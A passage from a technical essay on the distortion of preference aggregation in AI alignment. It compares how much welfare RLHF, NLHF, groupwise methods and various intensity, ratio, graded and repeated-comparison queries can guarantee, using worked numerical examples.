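
A larger committee can neglect fewer people, but it spreads the second answers more thinly. A committee of about √M options balances these two effects and gives distortion of order √M. With λ questions, each committee is smaller than the previous one by a factor of M^(1/λ), and applying the same argument at every step gives distortion of order M^(1/λ) for any constant λ. In August 2026, Shah still cited this as the standard result for a fixed number of queries.

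### What no rule can do

One question per person is not enough for a good worst-case guarantee. Suppose utilities need not be unit-sum, and all 90 voters say their favourite is worth 1. Each favourite has a total of 10 from its supporters, while b could be worth 90 or nothing. A rule that picks a favourite may achieve only a ninth of the possible welfare, and a rule that picks b may achieve none. Amanatidis and colleagues proved that the worst-case loss is of order m for every deterministic rule with one question per person, whatever it asks. For unit-sum utilities, they proved only that the loss is at least of order √m.

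The 2022 paper extended the lower bound to any constant number of questions, where no deterministic rule can do better than order m^(1/λ). This matches Ebadian and Shah's algorithm when there are at least as many people as options. The proof works by giving value one more place to hide than a person has questions. For two questions, imagine 10,000 people and 10,000 options, arranged like this:

| Place in the ranking | Options that share this place | People per option | Value a person reports if asked | Value a person may have if not asked |
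|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5,000 | 2 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Second | 50 | 200 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Third | 2 | 5,000 | 1 | 100 |

Everything below third place is worthless. Suppose we ask everyone how much they value their first and second places, and each of those options totals 20,000. Either of the third-place options might still be worth 100 to each of the 5,000 people who rank it third, for a total of 500,000, so choosing an option with 20,000 may lose a factor of 25. Choosing a third-place option may lose a factor of 100, because it could be worth 5,000 while the other is worth 500,000. Moving questions to third place would leave some first or second places unmeasured, and those could hold far more value.

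To keep the distortion below a constant for lists of any length, the number of questions has to grow. Caragiannis and Fehrs (2023), in *Beyond the worst case*, proved that it must grow at least in proportion to log m for deterministic rules. They divide each ranking into 2λ blocks of increasing length, followed by a worthless tail. With λ questions, a person can reveal the values in at most half of the blocks, and the options in most of the others may be worth m^(1/(3λ)) times as much as the rule has reason to think. The distortion is then at least m^(1/(3λ))/8. The best known method for constant distortion needs order log² m questions, and nobody knows whether order log m would be enough. (The same paper shows that a single question can do much better when utilities are random.)

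### From rates to actual lists

The table compares the two approaches, assuming that there are at least as many people as options and that utilities are not normalised.

| Questions per person | Top-λ guarantee, 10 options | Top-λ guarantee, 1,000 options | Committee rate M^(1/λ), 10 options | Committee rate M^(1/λ), 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded | unbounded |
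| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 5.5 | 500.5 | 3.2 | 31.6 |
| 3 | 4 | 334 | 2.2 | 10 |

(With unit-sum utilities and no questions, the corresponding rate for rules that pick a single winner is m², or 100 for ten options and a million for 1,000.)

The top-λ figures are guarantees, but the committee figures are only rates, which leave out large constants. Ebadian and Shah's proof uses an α just above 32. For 1,000 options, two questions and a committee of 32, the formula αM/k + k gives at least 1,032, which is worse than the guarantee for one question. With α = 4.91 and a committee of 70, it gives about 140, which is much better than 500.5 but still more than four times the rate in the table. The proof behind the smaller constant also relies on a fixed-point theorem, which shows that a suitable committee exists but gives no practical way to find it.

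For ten options, asking about everyone's top two gives a guarantee of 5.5, which is safer than the 9.2 from a committee of three and the 61.5% bound. Constants also limit the lower bounds. With two questions, the bound from Caragiannis and Fehrs exceeds 1 only when there are more than 262,144 options, so it rules out nothing for shorter lists.

Annotators usually see short lists. The InstructGPT contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and the top-λ rule seems the more useful of the two for lists of that length. With four answers, it guarantees a distortion of 4 with one question per person, 2.5 with two and 2 with three. The best scoring rule found for picking a single winner from four options using only rankings has a distortion of 8.33, even with unit-sum utilities. One question per person therefore cuts the worst case by about half without that assumption. But a developer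 who accepts both unit-sum utilities and a random choice can get 2.19 without asking any intensity questions.

The committee method has an advantage when the options far outnumber the people, as possible chatbot answers do. Its rate depends on the smaller of the two numbers, since 40 people can have at most 40 favourites. With 40 people and two questions each, the rate is 6.3 whether there are 1,000 options or a billion. But the method still needs everyone to rank all the options. Ebadian and Shah apply their result to problems with astronomically many options but acknowledge that collecting such rankings would be intractable.

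It is also harder to run than a questionnaire. Nobody can receive a second question until everyone has answered the first, because the answers determine the committee. Ebadian and Shah list this dependence between rounds as a limitation. In some problems, though, letting questions depend on earlier answers greatly reduces the number needed. Filos-Ratsikas and Kalantzis (2026), in *The Distortion of Stable Matching*, study how to pair up two groups of n people so that no two people would rather leave their partners for each other. One question per person achieves a distortion of 2 relative to the best such pairing. Getting below 2 takes order n questions per person if they are fixed in advance, but only order log n if they can depend on earlier answers. The top-λ rule needs only one round, since the rankings determine all of its questions.

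None of these results count the information people provide in their rankings. A complete ranking of 1,000 options contains about 8,500 bits, far more than a few numerical answers. Shah describes research that counts every bit a person provides, whether from a ranking or a rating. When the questions are chosen deterministically, achieving a distortion of d with m options takes about m/d bits per person, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 options and a distortion of 10, that is on the order of 100 bits, so most of the information in a full ranking may be unnecessary. Ebadian and Shah suggest assigning a weight to each comparison and a larger weight to each intensity query, then looking for the best method within a fixed total weight.

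## The case that comparisons already reveal intensity

The results so far assume that people always choose the option they value more. If people with weak preferences choose less consistently than people with strong ones, as in the Bradley-Terry model, a large set of plain choices already contains information about intensity.

Suppose a large population has equal numbers of people like Ana, Ben and Carla. The Anas and Bens value answer A 0.2 more than answer B, and the Carlas value B 1 more than A. Each person compares the two answers once and picks A with probability σ(β × (u(A) − u(B))).

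| β | Anas and Bens who pick A | Carlas who pick A | Share of all choices for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 27% | 46% |
| 5 | 73% | 0.7% | 49% |
| 10 | 88% | 0.005% | 59% |
| No noise | 100% | 0% | 67% |

Answer B has the higher total utility, and it wins the comparisons when β is below about 5.4. As β rises above that, the comparisons increasingly reflect only how many people prefer each answer. The case for relying on comparisons therefore depends on how noisy people's choices are.

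### What a reward model does with the frequencies

An answer's Borda score is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to an answer drawn at random from the comparison data. With enough data, a Bradley-Terry reward model that can assign any score to any answer ranks answers by their Borda scores.

The proof is short. Write P(y ≻ z) for the share of choices that favour y over z. For one pair, the expected loss is

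−P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(z ≻ y) log σ(r(z) − r(y))

Raising r(y) slightly changes this loss at the rate σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z). At the minimum, these rates must average to zero over all the rivals z that y might face, so

average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average of P(y ≻ z) = Borda score of y

The left-hand side applies the same increasing function to every answer's score, so an answer with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

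*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the identity to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournament results. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) brought the result to RLHF, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reproduces the proof. The result implies that RLHF with no KL penalty always outputs the Borda winner.

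The ranking depends on how common each answer is in the data. Suppose 60% of choices favour A over B, 60% favour A over C and 95% favour B over C. If all three answers are equally common, B has a Borda score of 0.62 and A has 0.57, even though a majority prefers A to each of the other two. B scores higher than A whenever C makes up more than 22% of the answers. A language model that writes many paraphrases of C can therefore change whether A or B gets the higher reward.

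The proof also requires the two answers in each pair to be independent draws. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proves the result when every pair gets the same number of votes and notes that it may fail otherwise. Another condition is that each answer's score can be adjusted separately, which real reward models don't meet because one network scores every answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose scores are a linear function of fixed features can rank one answer above another even when every annotator prefers the second.

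Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects take a majority vote on each pair before training and treat the minority's choices as noise. This discards the frequencies that the argument relies on to infer intensity, so a 51% win looks the same as a 99% win.

### From frequencies to welfare

Gölz and colleagues worked out how much welfare a method can guarantee from these frequencies. In their basic model, utilities lie between 0 and 1, and everyone has the same β. Each person compares one pair of answers, drawn independently from a common pool. The number of people is unlimited, so the data show exactly how often each answer beats each of the others.

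If the chance of choosing an answer rose linearly with the utility difference, averaging over people would turn win rates into differences in average utility, so comparisons would always identify the best answer. But the logistic curve flattens as differences grow. At β = 5, doubling the utility difference from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of choosing the preferred answer only from 92% to 99%.

The proof uses two straight lines that enclose the curve. For a utility difference d between 0 and 1,

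(σ(β) − ½) × d ≤ σ(βd) − ½ ≤ (β/4) × d

The upper line is the tangent at d = 0, and the lower line joins the curve's values at d = 0 and d = 1. At β = 5 their slopes are 1.25 and 0.493. It follows that for someone who values x at u and y at v,

σ(5(u − v)) − ½ ≤ 1.25u − 0.493v

When u is larger, this follows from the upper line, and when v is larger, it follows from the lower one. Averaging over everyone, with W now standing for average utility, gives

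P(x ≻ y) − ½ ≤ 1.25 W(x) − 0.493 W(y)

So if x wins at least half of its comparisons with y, x's welfare is at least 0.493/1.25, or 39%, of y's. A method can therefore guarantee 39% of the best possible welfare by finding something that no answer beats.

A single unbeaten answer may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. But there is always an unbeaten lottery, which social choice theorists call a maximal lottery: a random choice among the answers that wins at least half the time against any rival. In this cycle, if the three majorities are equally large, the maximal lottery chooses each answer a third of the time.

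Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards a maximal lottery. Instead of giving each answer a score, it estimates which of two answers people would prefer, and it trains the language model to win such comparisons against versions of itself. Since the best answer cannot beat the resulting lottery, NLHF's distortion at β = 5 is at most 1/0.39, or 2.53. For any β, the bound is

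(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

RLHF has a weaker guarantee than NLHF. The Borda winner wins at least half of its comparisons against a random answer from the pool, so its welfare is at least 39% of the pool's average. But the best answer may be much better than that average. Bounding the winner against the best answer therefore takes two steps, from the winner to the pool and from the pool to the best answer. Each step contributes the same factor, so the upper bound for RLHF is the square of the bound for NLHF.

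| β | Chance of picking an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | NLHF guarantee | RLHF's worst case, without a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | between 1.12 and 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | between 3.48 and 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | between 8.03 and 25.0 |

For large β, NLHF's bound is close to β/2, while RLHF's worst case is between order β and order β². DPO has the same bounds as RLHF because its loss has the same optimum. To show what a realistic β might be, Gölz and colleagues suppose that someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6, which gives a bound of 2.34 for NLHF and 5.5 for RLHF without a KL limit.

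### What an even split can hide

Suppose that β is 5 and that a quarter of people strongly prefer A, while the rest slightly prefer B:

| | Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of picking A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 25% | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Majority | 75% | 0 | 0.137 | 33.6% |
| Average | | 0.25 | 0.102 | 50% |

The votes split evenly, as they would if everyone were indifferent or if A and B swapped places in the table. Yet A is better by about 0.15 on average, and its welfare is 2.4 times B's. Collecting a million more comparisons from new people would only confirm the 50% split.

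With two answers, tossing a coin limits the loss, since it averages 0.176 compared with 0.25 for the best answer. More answers make the loss worse. If nine answers are like B and only one is like A, every pair splits evenly, so the data can't identify the one like A. A random draw then averages 0.117, and the best answer's value is 2.1 times as high. This ratio approaches 2.53 as the number of answers grows and the minority shrinks, with its opponents caring correspondingly less.

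That is exactly the bound for NLHF, and the same construction works for every β. No method that gets one comparison from each person can guarantee a lower distortion, so by this measure NLHF is optimal. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) examines repeated comparisons by the same person, which reveal individual utility differences, as a way to avoid this limit.

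The loss occurs because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) analyses a case with linear utilities and normally distributed data, in which RLHF learns a weighted average of people's utilities. Each person's weight is the average slope of the logistic curve at their own utility differences. The slope is 0.25 where someone is indifferent but only 0.007 at the minority's preference in the table, so people with strong preferences get less weight. Another nonlinear curve would not solve the problem, because any such curve allows two populations to have identical win rates but different welfare, as Halpern and colleagues explain.

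When β is lower, the gap in value between A and B at an even split is smaller. At β = 1, the majority would have to prefer B by 0.31 to offset the same minority, and A would be better by only 0.017.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example where this could matter. A company trains a chatbot on feedback from college applicants, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Not mentioning the grant helps the majority slightly but seriously harms applicants who need the money.

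Suppose that 20% of applicants value the information at 1, the other 80% slightly prefer something else, and β is 5. Including the information is better for total welfare if the majority's preference is weaker than 0.25, but it wins the comparisons only if that preference is weaker than 0.10. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the comparisons favour the wrong answer. Without noise, though, the information would lose however weak the majority's preference was.

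Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that fitting a model by least squares to people's numerical utilities recovers the average utility of each answer. Accurate intensity reports would therefore settle both examples.

### Noise instead of a short list

The 90 voters in the earlier example gave identical ballots whether option b was worthless or by far the best. Suppose a large population has the same mix of preferences, β is 5, and each person makes one comparison. If people value only their favourites, b wins 45% of its comparisons against each favourite, because most people are indifferent between the two and choose at random. If b is by far the best option, it wins between 83% and 88% of them. The reward model scores b lowest in the first case and highest in the second.

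With noise-free rankings and unit-sum utilities, worst-case distortion grows with the number of options, even for the best lottery. At β = 5, NLHF's distortion bound is 2.53 for any number of options, so it stays informative for chatbots, which have a very large number of possible responses. The bound also doesn't require complete rankings or unit-sum utilities.

However, the bounds grow with β. As people become more consistent, the information about intensity disappears, and in the limit the frequencies show only how many people prefer each option. The Borda rule's distortion is then infinite, as it was for the 90 voters.

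The number of options still affects how much data a method needs. If all options are equally common in the comparisons, the error bound that Gölz and colleagues prove for NLHF requires the number of people to grow roughly with the square of the number of options. Going from ten options to 1,000 would take about 10,000 times as many people. The error is also inversely proportional to β, so the noise that reveals intensity makes it slower to learn anything from the choices. (The theorems ignore what a reward model can infer from similar answers.)

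### When the model must stay close to its reference policy

The RLHF bounds in the table assume that the trained model can move as far as it likes from its reference policy. With a KL limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β. Suppose β is 10 and a prompt has three possible answers:

| | Share of people | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 99.95% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | 0.05% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

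R is by far the best answer, but the reference policy almost never writes it, and the KL limit prevents the trained model from writing it much more often. The reference policy writes P and Q about equally often, and the limit allows the model to move freely between them. P is worth about 220 times as much as Q on average and wins 73% of their direct comparisons.

Suppose R is 10,000 times as common as P or Q in the comparison data. Nearly all the data on P and Q then comes from comparisons with R. Both almost always lose, but Q wins 0.050% of the time because of the minority, while P wins only 0.035%. The reward model therefore scores Q above P, and RLHF trains the language model to give Q almost every time. Without the KL limit, this mistake would do no harm, because R has the highest score.

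Gölz and colleagues use the same construction for any β. The best available policy is about 3 times as good as RLHF's at β = 5, and almost 22,000 times as good at β = 15. NLHF avoids this failure because it uses the direct comparisons between P and Q. Its bound is the same with or without a KL limit.

This example requires comparison data that is very different from the reference policy's outputs. Gölz and colleagues left open what happens when the two match. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) showed in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* that, in this case, a version of RLHF that clips rewards has distortion of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

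When an answer's frequency in the comparison data differs from its frequency under the reference policy, the loss depends on B, a bound on the logarithm of the ratio between the two. For example, if the frequencies never differ by more than a factor of 1,000, B is 6.9. In what *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* calls a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, apart from logarithmic factors. This can still be substantial, but it does not grow exponentially with β. The paper describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

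The exponential result is therefore more a reason to be careful about the data than an argument against RLHF itself. A developer who asks annotators to compare fresh answers from the reference policy has no mismatch, but reusing comparisons between other models' answers could create a large one.

Gölz and colleagues also prove that if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently, no function of β bounds RLHF's distortion, although NLHF's bound still holds. They raise this as a concern for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

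### Different answers for different groups

All these methods give everyone the same mix of answers. In the 25/75 example, even the best single answer, A, is worth nothing to three quarters of people. If a chatbot could tell the two groups apart, it could give A to the minority and B to the majority. Average utility would then be 0.35, compared with 0.25 for A alone. Chatbots with user accounts often have information that could help tell the groups apart, such as custom instructions and saved memories.

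Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, use such information to extend NLHF's guarantee to groups that the developer lists in advance. The hard part is that groups may overlap, and someone who is both a nurse and a kidney patient can receive only one mix of answers. Training separately on every combination of ten groups could create up to 1,024 learning problems, each with a small fraction of the data.

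Their algorithm, groupwise learning from human feedback (GLHF), keeps a lottery over answers and a weight for each group. It gives each user a weighted mixture of the lotteries for the groups they belong to. When that user compares two answers, the algorithm shifts those lotteries towards the winner and gives more weight to the groups whose lotteries favoured the winner more strongly than the mixture did. The final policy averages the policies from all rounds of training.

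With enough data, no fixed lottery beats this policy on average within any of the listed groups. The same two straight lines then give a welfare guarantee for each group. At β = 5, every group's distortion is at most about 2.53, measured against the best single lottery for that group. Each user still makes only one comparison. The data needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users, so a group with 1% of users requires roughly 100 times as many comparisons as the whole population would alone.

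Nothing can improve this worst case if group membership is unrelated to preferences. Groups whose members want similar things do better. To show this, Brodkey and colleagues measure how far each person falls short of the utility of their own favourite answer. At β = 5, a group's welfare is below its best by at most 1.53 times the average shortfall that its members would have under their group's best lottery, plus sampling error. If they all share a favourite and the KL limit allows the model to give it every time, the shortfall is zero and the distortion approaches 1. (GLHF also lowered the measured distortion in an experiment with people's coffee ratings.)

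So if everyone with weak kidneys prefers the ibuprofen warning, they can get it without anyone asking how much it matters to them. But the developer has to list the right group and know who belongs to it. If Carla has never told the chatbot about her kidneys, the algorithm cannot give her the answer meant for that group.

### Frequency and importance

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies reflect how easy a difference is to see as well as how much it matters. All of these guarantees assume this problem away, because the theorems use the same β for every pair. At β = 5, a 99% choice rate implies a utility difference of 0.92, whether the flaw is an obvious spelling mistake or dangerous medical advice. If the spelling mistake actually lowers utility by only 0.02, people are judging that pair as if β were about 230.

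The objection that β varies between pairs doesn't invalidate the proof for NLHF, but if β does vary, the upper line must use the highest β and the lower line the lowest. This can make the guarantee almost useless. If β ranges from 5 to 230, the guarantee weakens from 2.53 to about 117.

How much this matters in practice depends on whether the model has to trade off one prompt against another. Gölz and colleagues consider one prompt at a time and assume that the model can learn the best mix of answers for each. Such a model would correct both the spelling and the medical advice, so their relative importance would not matter. Relative importance matters when limited capacity forces the model to choose between prompts, as in Whitfill and Slocum's theorem.

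It can also matter within a single prompt, if one answer has the spelling mistake and another has the dangerous advice. Comparing those two answers directly would usually be enough if annotators agree about which flaw is worse, since those who notice both flaws will choose the answer with the spelling mistake. When annotators disagree, easily noticed differences bring back the original problem. Ana and Ben hardly care which ibuprofen answer they get, but they can easily see which is shorter and friendlier. If they choose that one every time, they outvote Carla two to one, just as they would if their choices had no noise.

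Asking annotators how much an improvement is worth could distinguish the spelling mistake from the dangerous advice, and Ana's preference from Carla's. It would not help when annotators fail to notice that the advice is dangerous, because they may choose either answer and will not say the safer one is worth much more.

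## The case for questions between a ranking and a rating

Suppose we also ask Ana, Ben and Carla whether the ibuprofen answer they prefer is at least twice as good as the other. Ana and Ben say no, since 0.6 is only 1.5 times 0.4. Carla says yes. So on the unit-sum scale, Ana and Ben value A at less than 0.67, and Carla values B at 0.67 or more. Picking B then guarantees a ratio no worse than 1.25, without anyone having to put a number on an answer. With the votes alone, no single pick could guarantee better than 2.

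Several kinds of question fall between a plain choice and a rating in this way. How much their answers reveal depends heavily on what the developer assumes about people's utilities.

### "At least twice as good"

Amanatidis and colleagues call a ratio question like this one a comparison query. Their search method finds cut-offs in each person's ranking. It needs one numerical answer per person, the value of their favourite option. They showed that ratio questions can replace even that numerical question if each person's utilities sum to 1.

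Suppose someone has ranked four answers. Their replies show that the second is worth at least half as much as the first, the third between a quarter and a half as much, and the fourth between an eighth and a quarter. The four values then add up to between 1.875 and 2.75 times the first. Since they must add up to 1, the first is worth between 0.36 and 0.53. Closer cut-offs would narrow this range.

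With 1,000 options, the same procedure uses 20 cut-offs, each half the previous one, and about ten yes/no questions per cut-off. These answers, about 200 per person, are enough to keep the distortion to about 4. The number of questions grows in proportion to log² m, as it did when people also gave one number.

Unit-sum is essential here because ratio answers, like plain choices, stay the same when all of a person's utilities are multiplied by 100. Ratio questions also need a zero point, so an annotator who says "twice as good" must have some idea of what a worthless answer would be. Adding 2 to every utility in the table would change nobody's preferences, but it would change Carla's yes to a no, because 3 is less than twice 2.

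### Marking the strong gaps in a ranking

*Voting with Intensive Preferences* (Kahng, Latifian and Shah) lets voters mark the places in a ranking where their enthusiasm drops sharply. In one example, a vegetarian student ranks four restaurants and places a mark after the second, because the last two have little she can eat. A mark means that the option below it is worth at most α times as much as the option above it. If α is 0, everything below the first mark is worthless, and if α is 1, a mark adds nothing to the ranking.

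In the example with 90 voters, one yes-or-no answer from each voter can improve the guarantee considerably. With rankings alone, no single pick could guarantee a ratio better than 41. Suppose each voter also says whether their favourite is at least twice as good as option b, their second choice. If they all say no, picking b guarantees a ratio of about 1.3. If they all say yes, b may still be worthless, and picking one of the favourites may still give a ratio of about 15.

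Kahng and colleagues proved that when every voter has such a gap after their first choice, the best distortion for rules that pick a single winner is of order α²m² + 1. Plurality achieves this without using the marks or the value of α. The improvement therefore comes from voters having strong favourites, and asking about the gap adds little if the developer already knows they do.

Marks are more useful when only some voters have strong preferences. In the earlier example with 100 options and ten groups of 100 voters, any lottery based on rankings alone may lose a factor of 5.7, because it gives at least one group's favourite little chance of being picked. Suppose the 100 supporters of that favourite mark a gap at every step of their rankings, with α = ½. Each supporter's utilities then at least halve with each step down the ranking, and they add up to 1, so each supporter values the favourite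 at 0.5 or more. If the options are spread evenly over the lower places in the rankings, picking that favourite keeps the loss below a factor of 3. With 10,000 options and 100 groups, a rule that ignores the marks may lose a factor of 50, while one that uses them can keep the loss below a factor of 4.

Kahng and colleagues call this kind of loss the price of ignorance. For lotteries and any fixed α below 1, it can be of order √m, which is as large as it could be. If marking is voluntary, the worst-case distortion is no better than for plain rankings, because there may be no marks at all.

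A designer can instead fix α and require everyone to mark every gap that qualifies. A missing mark then shows that the lower option is worth more than α times the higher one. The worst case for lotteries still stays at order √m, whatever the value of α. For rules that pick a single winner, it stays at order m² for any fixed α below 1, such as one half. If α shrinks as the list grows, the proven lower bound is weaker but always at least order m^(5/4), and nobody knows whether a rule can achieve that.

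These results are poor compared with the constant distortion that ratio questions achieve. Mandatory marks on 1,000 options give the answers to 999 ratio questions per person, far more than the 200 above, but they compare only neighbours in the ranking. The 200 questions compare the favourite directly with options much further down. If α is one half and someone marks none of the nine gaps between ten options, the top option may be worth the same as the bottom one or almost 512 times as much.

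### Knowing how many people feel strongly

Abramowitz, Anshelevich and Zhu (2019) studied strong preferences in the metric setting. In their model, as Amanatidis and colleagues describe it, the designer knows how many people are at least τ times closer to one option than to another, but doesn't know anyone's exact distances.

In the earlier metric example, one voter was halfway between options a and b and ranked a first, and the other was at b. Picking a led to three times the lowest possible total distance. With a threshold of τ = 2, the designer also learns that the first voter prefers a weakly and the second prefers b strongly. Picking b then guarantees a total distance at most 1.4 times the lowest possible. The threshold helps even when both voters report the same strength of preference. Either pick then guarantees a ratio of at most 2 if both preferences are strong and at most 1.67 if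 both are weak.

Distances have a natural zero, so "twice as close" has a clear meaning and they need no normalisation. The guarantee still depends on the triangle inequality, which may not hold for chatbot answers.

### Indifference or a split

Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per person cannot distinguish a population in which everyone is indifferent from one evenly divided between strong opposing preferences, because each answer wins half of the time in both.

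Asking the same people again can tell these populations apart. Suppose β is 5 and people's errors are independent. Indifferent people pick the same answer twice half the time, while people who value one answer at 1 and the other at 0 do so 98.7% of the time.

A second repetition does not always show which answer is better, though. In the earlier example, a quarter of people strongly preferred A and the rest slightly preferred B, so the votes split evenly. If everyone compares the answers twice, 33% pick A both times and 33% pick B both times. If everyone compares them three times, 27% pick A every time and only 22% pick B every time, which shows that the strong minority is on A's side. (People who remember their first choice may simply repeat it, which would make a weak preference look strong.)

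Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, found that comparisons of different pairs can reveal more than repeated comparisons of the same pair. They describe each answer by d features, such as caution and formality, and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, with weights θ. A comparison depends on the two answers only through q, the first answer's features minus the second's, and the person picks the first answer if θ · q is positive. The developer can create a pair whose features differ in any direction.

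Under these assumptions, one comparison per person reveals the average weights. To see why, choose q at random from all directions, record q if the person picks the first answer, and record zero otherwise. For any one person,

average of what is recorded = c × θ

where c is a known constant, equal to 1/π with two features. The directions that a person accepts are spread evenly around θ, so everything except θ itself cancels out. Averaging over people gives c times the average weights, and the average weights determine the average utility of every possible answer. The number of people needed grows only in proportion to d.

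This seems to contradict the previous section, where one comparison per person could leave a large loss of welfare. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also presents a proof that the expected reward cannot be learned from anonymous preferences. The results differ because Ge and colleagues require every person's list of weights to have length 1. Someone who cares little about caution must then care a lot about something else, and other comparisons will reveal it. If Carla cares ten times as much as Ana about everything, the model still gives them equal weight. The length requirement plays the same role as unit-sum normalisation, and it excludes much of what intensity questions are meant to detect.

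It also changes the role of noise. When choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the average weights are still identifiable, but Ge and colleagues show that more consistent choices give a stronger signal. In the work of Gölz and colleagues, more consistent choices had the opposite effect.

### What a second comparison adds

One comparison per person still leaves the spread of preferences unknown. Consider two populations:

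| | Half of the people | The other half | Effect of a more cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population 1 | want caution | want the opposite | half gain 1, half lose 1 |
| Population 2 | want formality | want the opposite | nobody gains or loses |

Every pair of answers splits the vote evenly in both populations, but a developer can tell the populations apart by asking each person about two pairs. In the first pair, the more cautious answer is also slightly more formal, and in the second it is slightly less formal. Everyone in population 1 picks the more cautious answer both times or neither time, while everyone in population 2 picks it exactly once. Each pair still splits evenly on its own, so the developer has to know which two choices came from the same person, and datasets that drop annotator identifiers lose that information.

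Ge and colleagues proved that two comparisons per person identify the entire distribution of weights, not just the spread. One comparison per person already identifies every average that changes sign when all the weights do, such as the mean and the skew. The remaining averages, including the spread, come from products of two such quantities, which can be estimated from two answers by the same person.

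Even when a quantity can be identified in principle, estimating it can require an enormous dataset. For the spread, the number of people needed again grows roughly in proportion to d. For the fourth moment, a finer detail of the distribution, the bound grows with d² if each person makes four comparisons and with (d + 1)¹⁴ if each makes two. With ten features (d = 10), (d + 1)¹⁴ is about 380 trillion. These are upper bounds, so better methods might need fewer people.

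Utilitarian welfare does not depend on the spread. A more cautious answer has an average utility of zero in both populations, so if the linear model holds, the second comparison does not help a developer who wants only the highest average. The spread matters to a developer who wants to avoid answers that make some people better off and others worse off. It also matters when a chatbot can let people choose between a cautious answer and a bold one, which raises average utility from 0 to 1 in population 1 but does not change it in population 2.

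### One graded comparison

One graded comparison can replace two plain ones. Ge and colleagues consider the question "is this answer better than that one by at least τ?", where the threshold τ lies between 0 and 1. In the table, half of population 1 would say that a more cautious answer is better by at least 0.5, and nobody in population 2 would. Plain comparisons don't show this difference because each person who says yes cancels out an opposite who says no. With a threshold, someone who is nearly indifferent says no whichever answer is proposed as better.

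Ge and colleagues proved that one such answer per person identifies the entire distribution for almost every τ. At isolated values of τ, some detail of the distribution can't be recovered from the answers, but the average and spread still can. Near those values, small sampling errors become large errors in the estimate, and they leave open how many people the method would need.

The assumptions are also stricter than for plain comparisons. The developer has to create pairs whose difference has a known size as well as a known direction. Everyone must also apply the same threshold. If Ana says "much better" when the difference is 0.3 and Carla only when it is 0.7, their answers reflect both how strongly they feel and how they use words. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that asking about intensity properly is not trivial in practice.

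A milder change would let people say that two answers are about equally good. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement comes from lasting differences between people or from views that a forced choice conceals. Even with only one question per person, an "about the same" option would distinguish a group in which everyone is indifferent from one that is strongly split, as long as indifferent people choose it and others don't choose it to save effort.

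### The best of three

Asking people for the best of three answers doesn't require them to judge how strongly they prefer it, but it can distinguish populations that pairwise comparisons cannot. Suppose A and B are friendly reassurances and C is a warning. In one population, half of the people prefer both reassurances to the warning, the other half prefer the warning to both, and each half is evenly divided between A and B. In another population, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but half of the people in the first would choose C as the best of the three, compared with a third in the second.

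The two populations differ in correlation, meaning whether people who like one answer also tend to like another. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) shows that pairwise comparisons cannot identify these correlations but best-of-three choices can. It also gives an efficient method for estimating them, with a guarantee for finite datasets.

Correlations help a developer decide which answers to offer together. In the first population, a chatbot that offers A and C has an answer to suit every user, while one that offers A and B disappoints half of them. Full rankings already contain this information, since a person's ranking of three answers shows which of the three they like best. The InstructGPT contractors' rankings contained it too, but the training method lost it by splitting the rankings into pairs. Neither correlations nor rankings show how strongly people feel.

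### How long people take to choose

Developers can also record how long an annotator takes to choose, which requires no extra question. Halpern and colleagues note that response time can carry information about intensity that is lost when only the choice is recorded. They cite two 2026 papers by Federico Echenique and co-authors on estimating preferences from response times, one of which deals with people whose preferences differ.

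A common model in psychology, the drift-diffusion model, explains why the time might matter. It treats a decision as a noisy running total of evidence that drifts towards the preferred option and stops when it reaches a limit on either side. A stronger preference makes the total drift faster. If v is the utility difference and a is the distance to each limit, then, in suitable units,

chance of picking the preferred option = σ(2av)

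average time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model with β = 2a. At β = 5, the two formulas give:

| Utility difference | Chance of picking the preferred answer | Average time (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6.3 |
| 0.25 | 78% | 5.5 |
| 0.5 | 92% | 4.2 |
| 1 | 99.3% | 2.5 |

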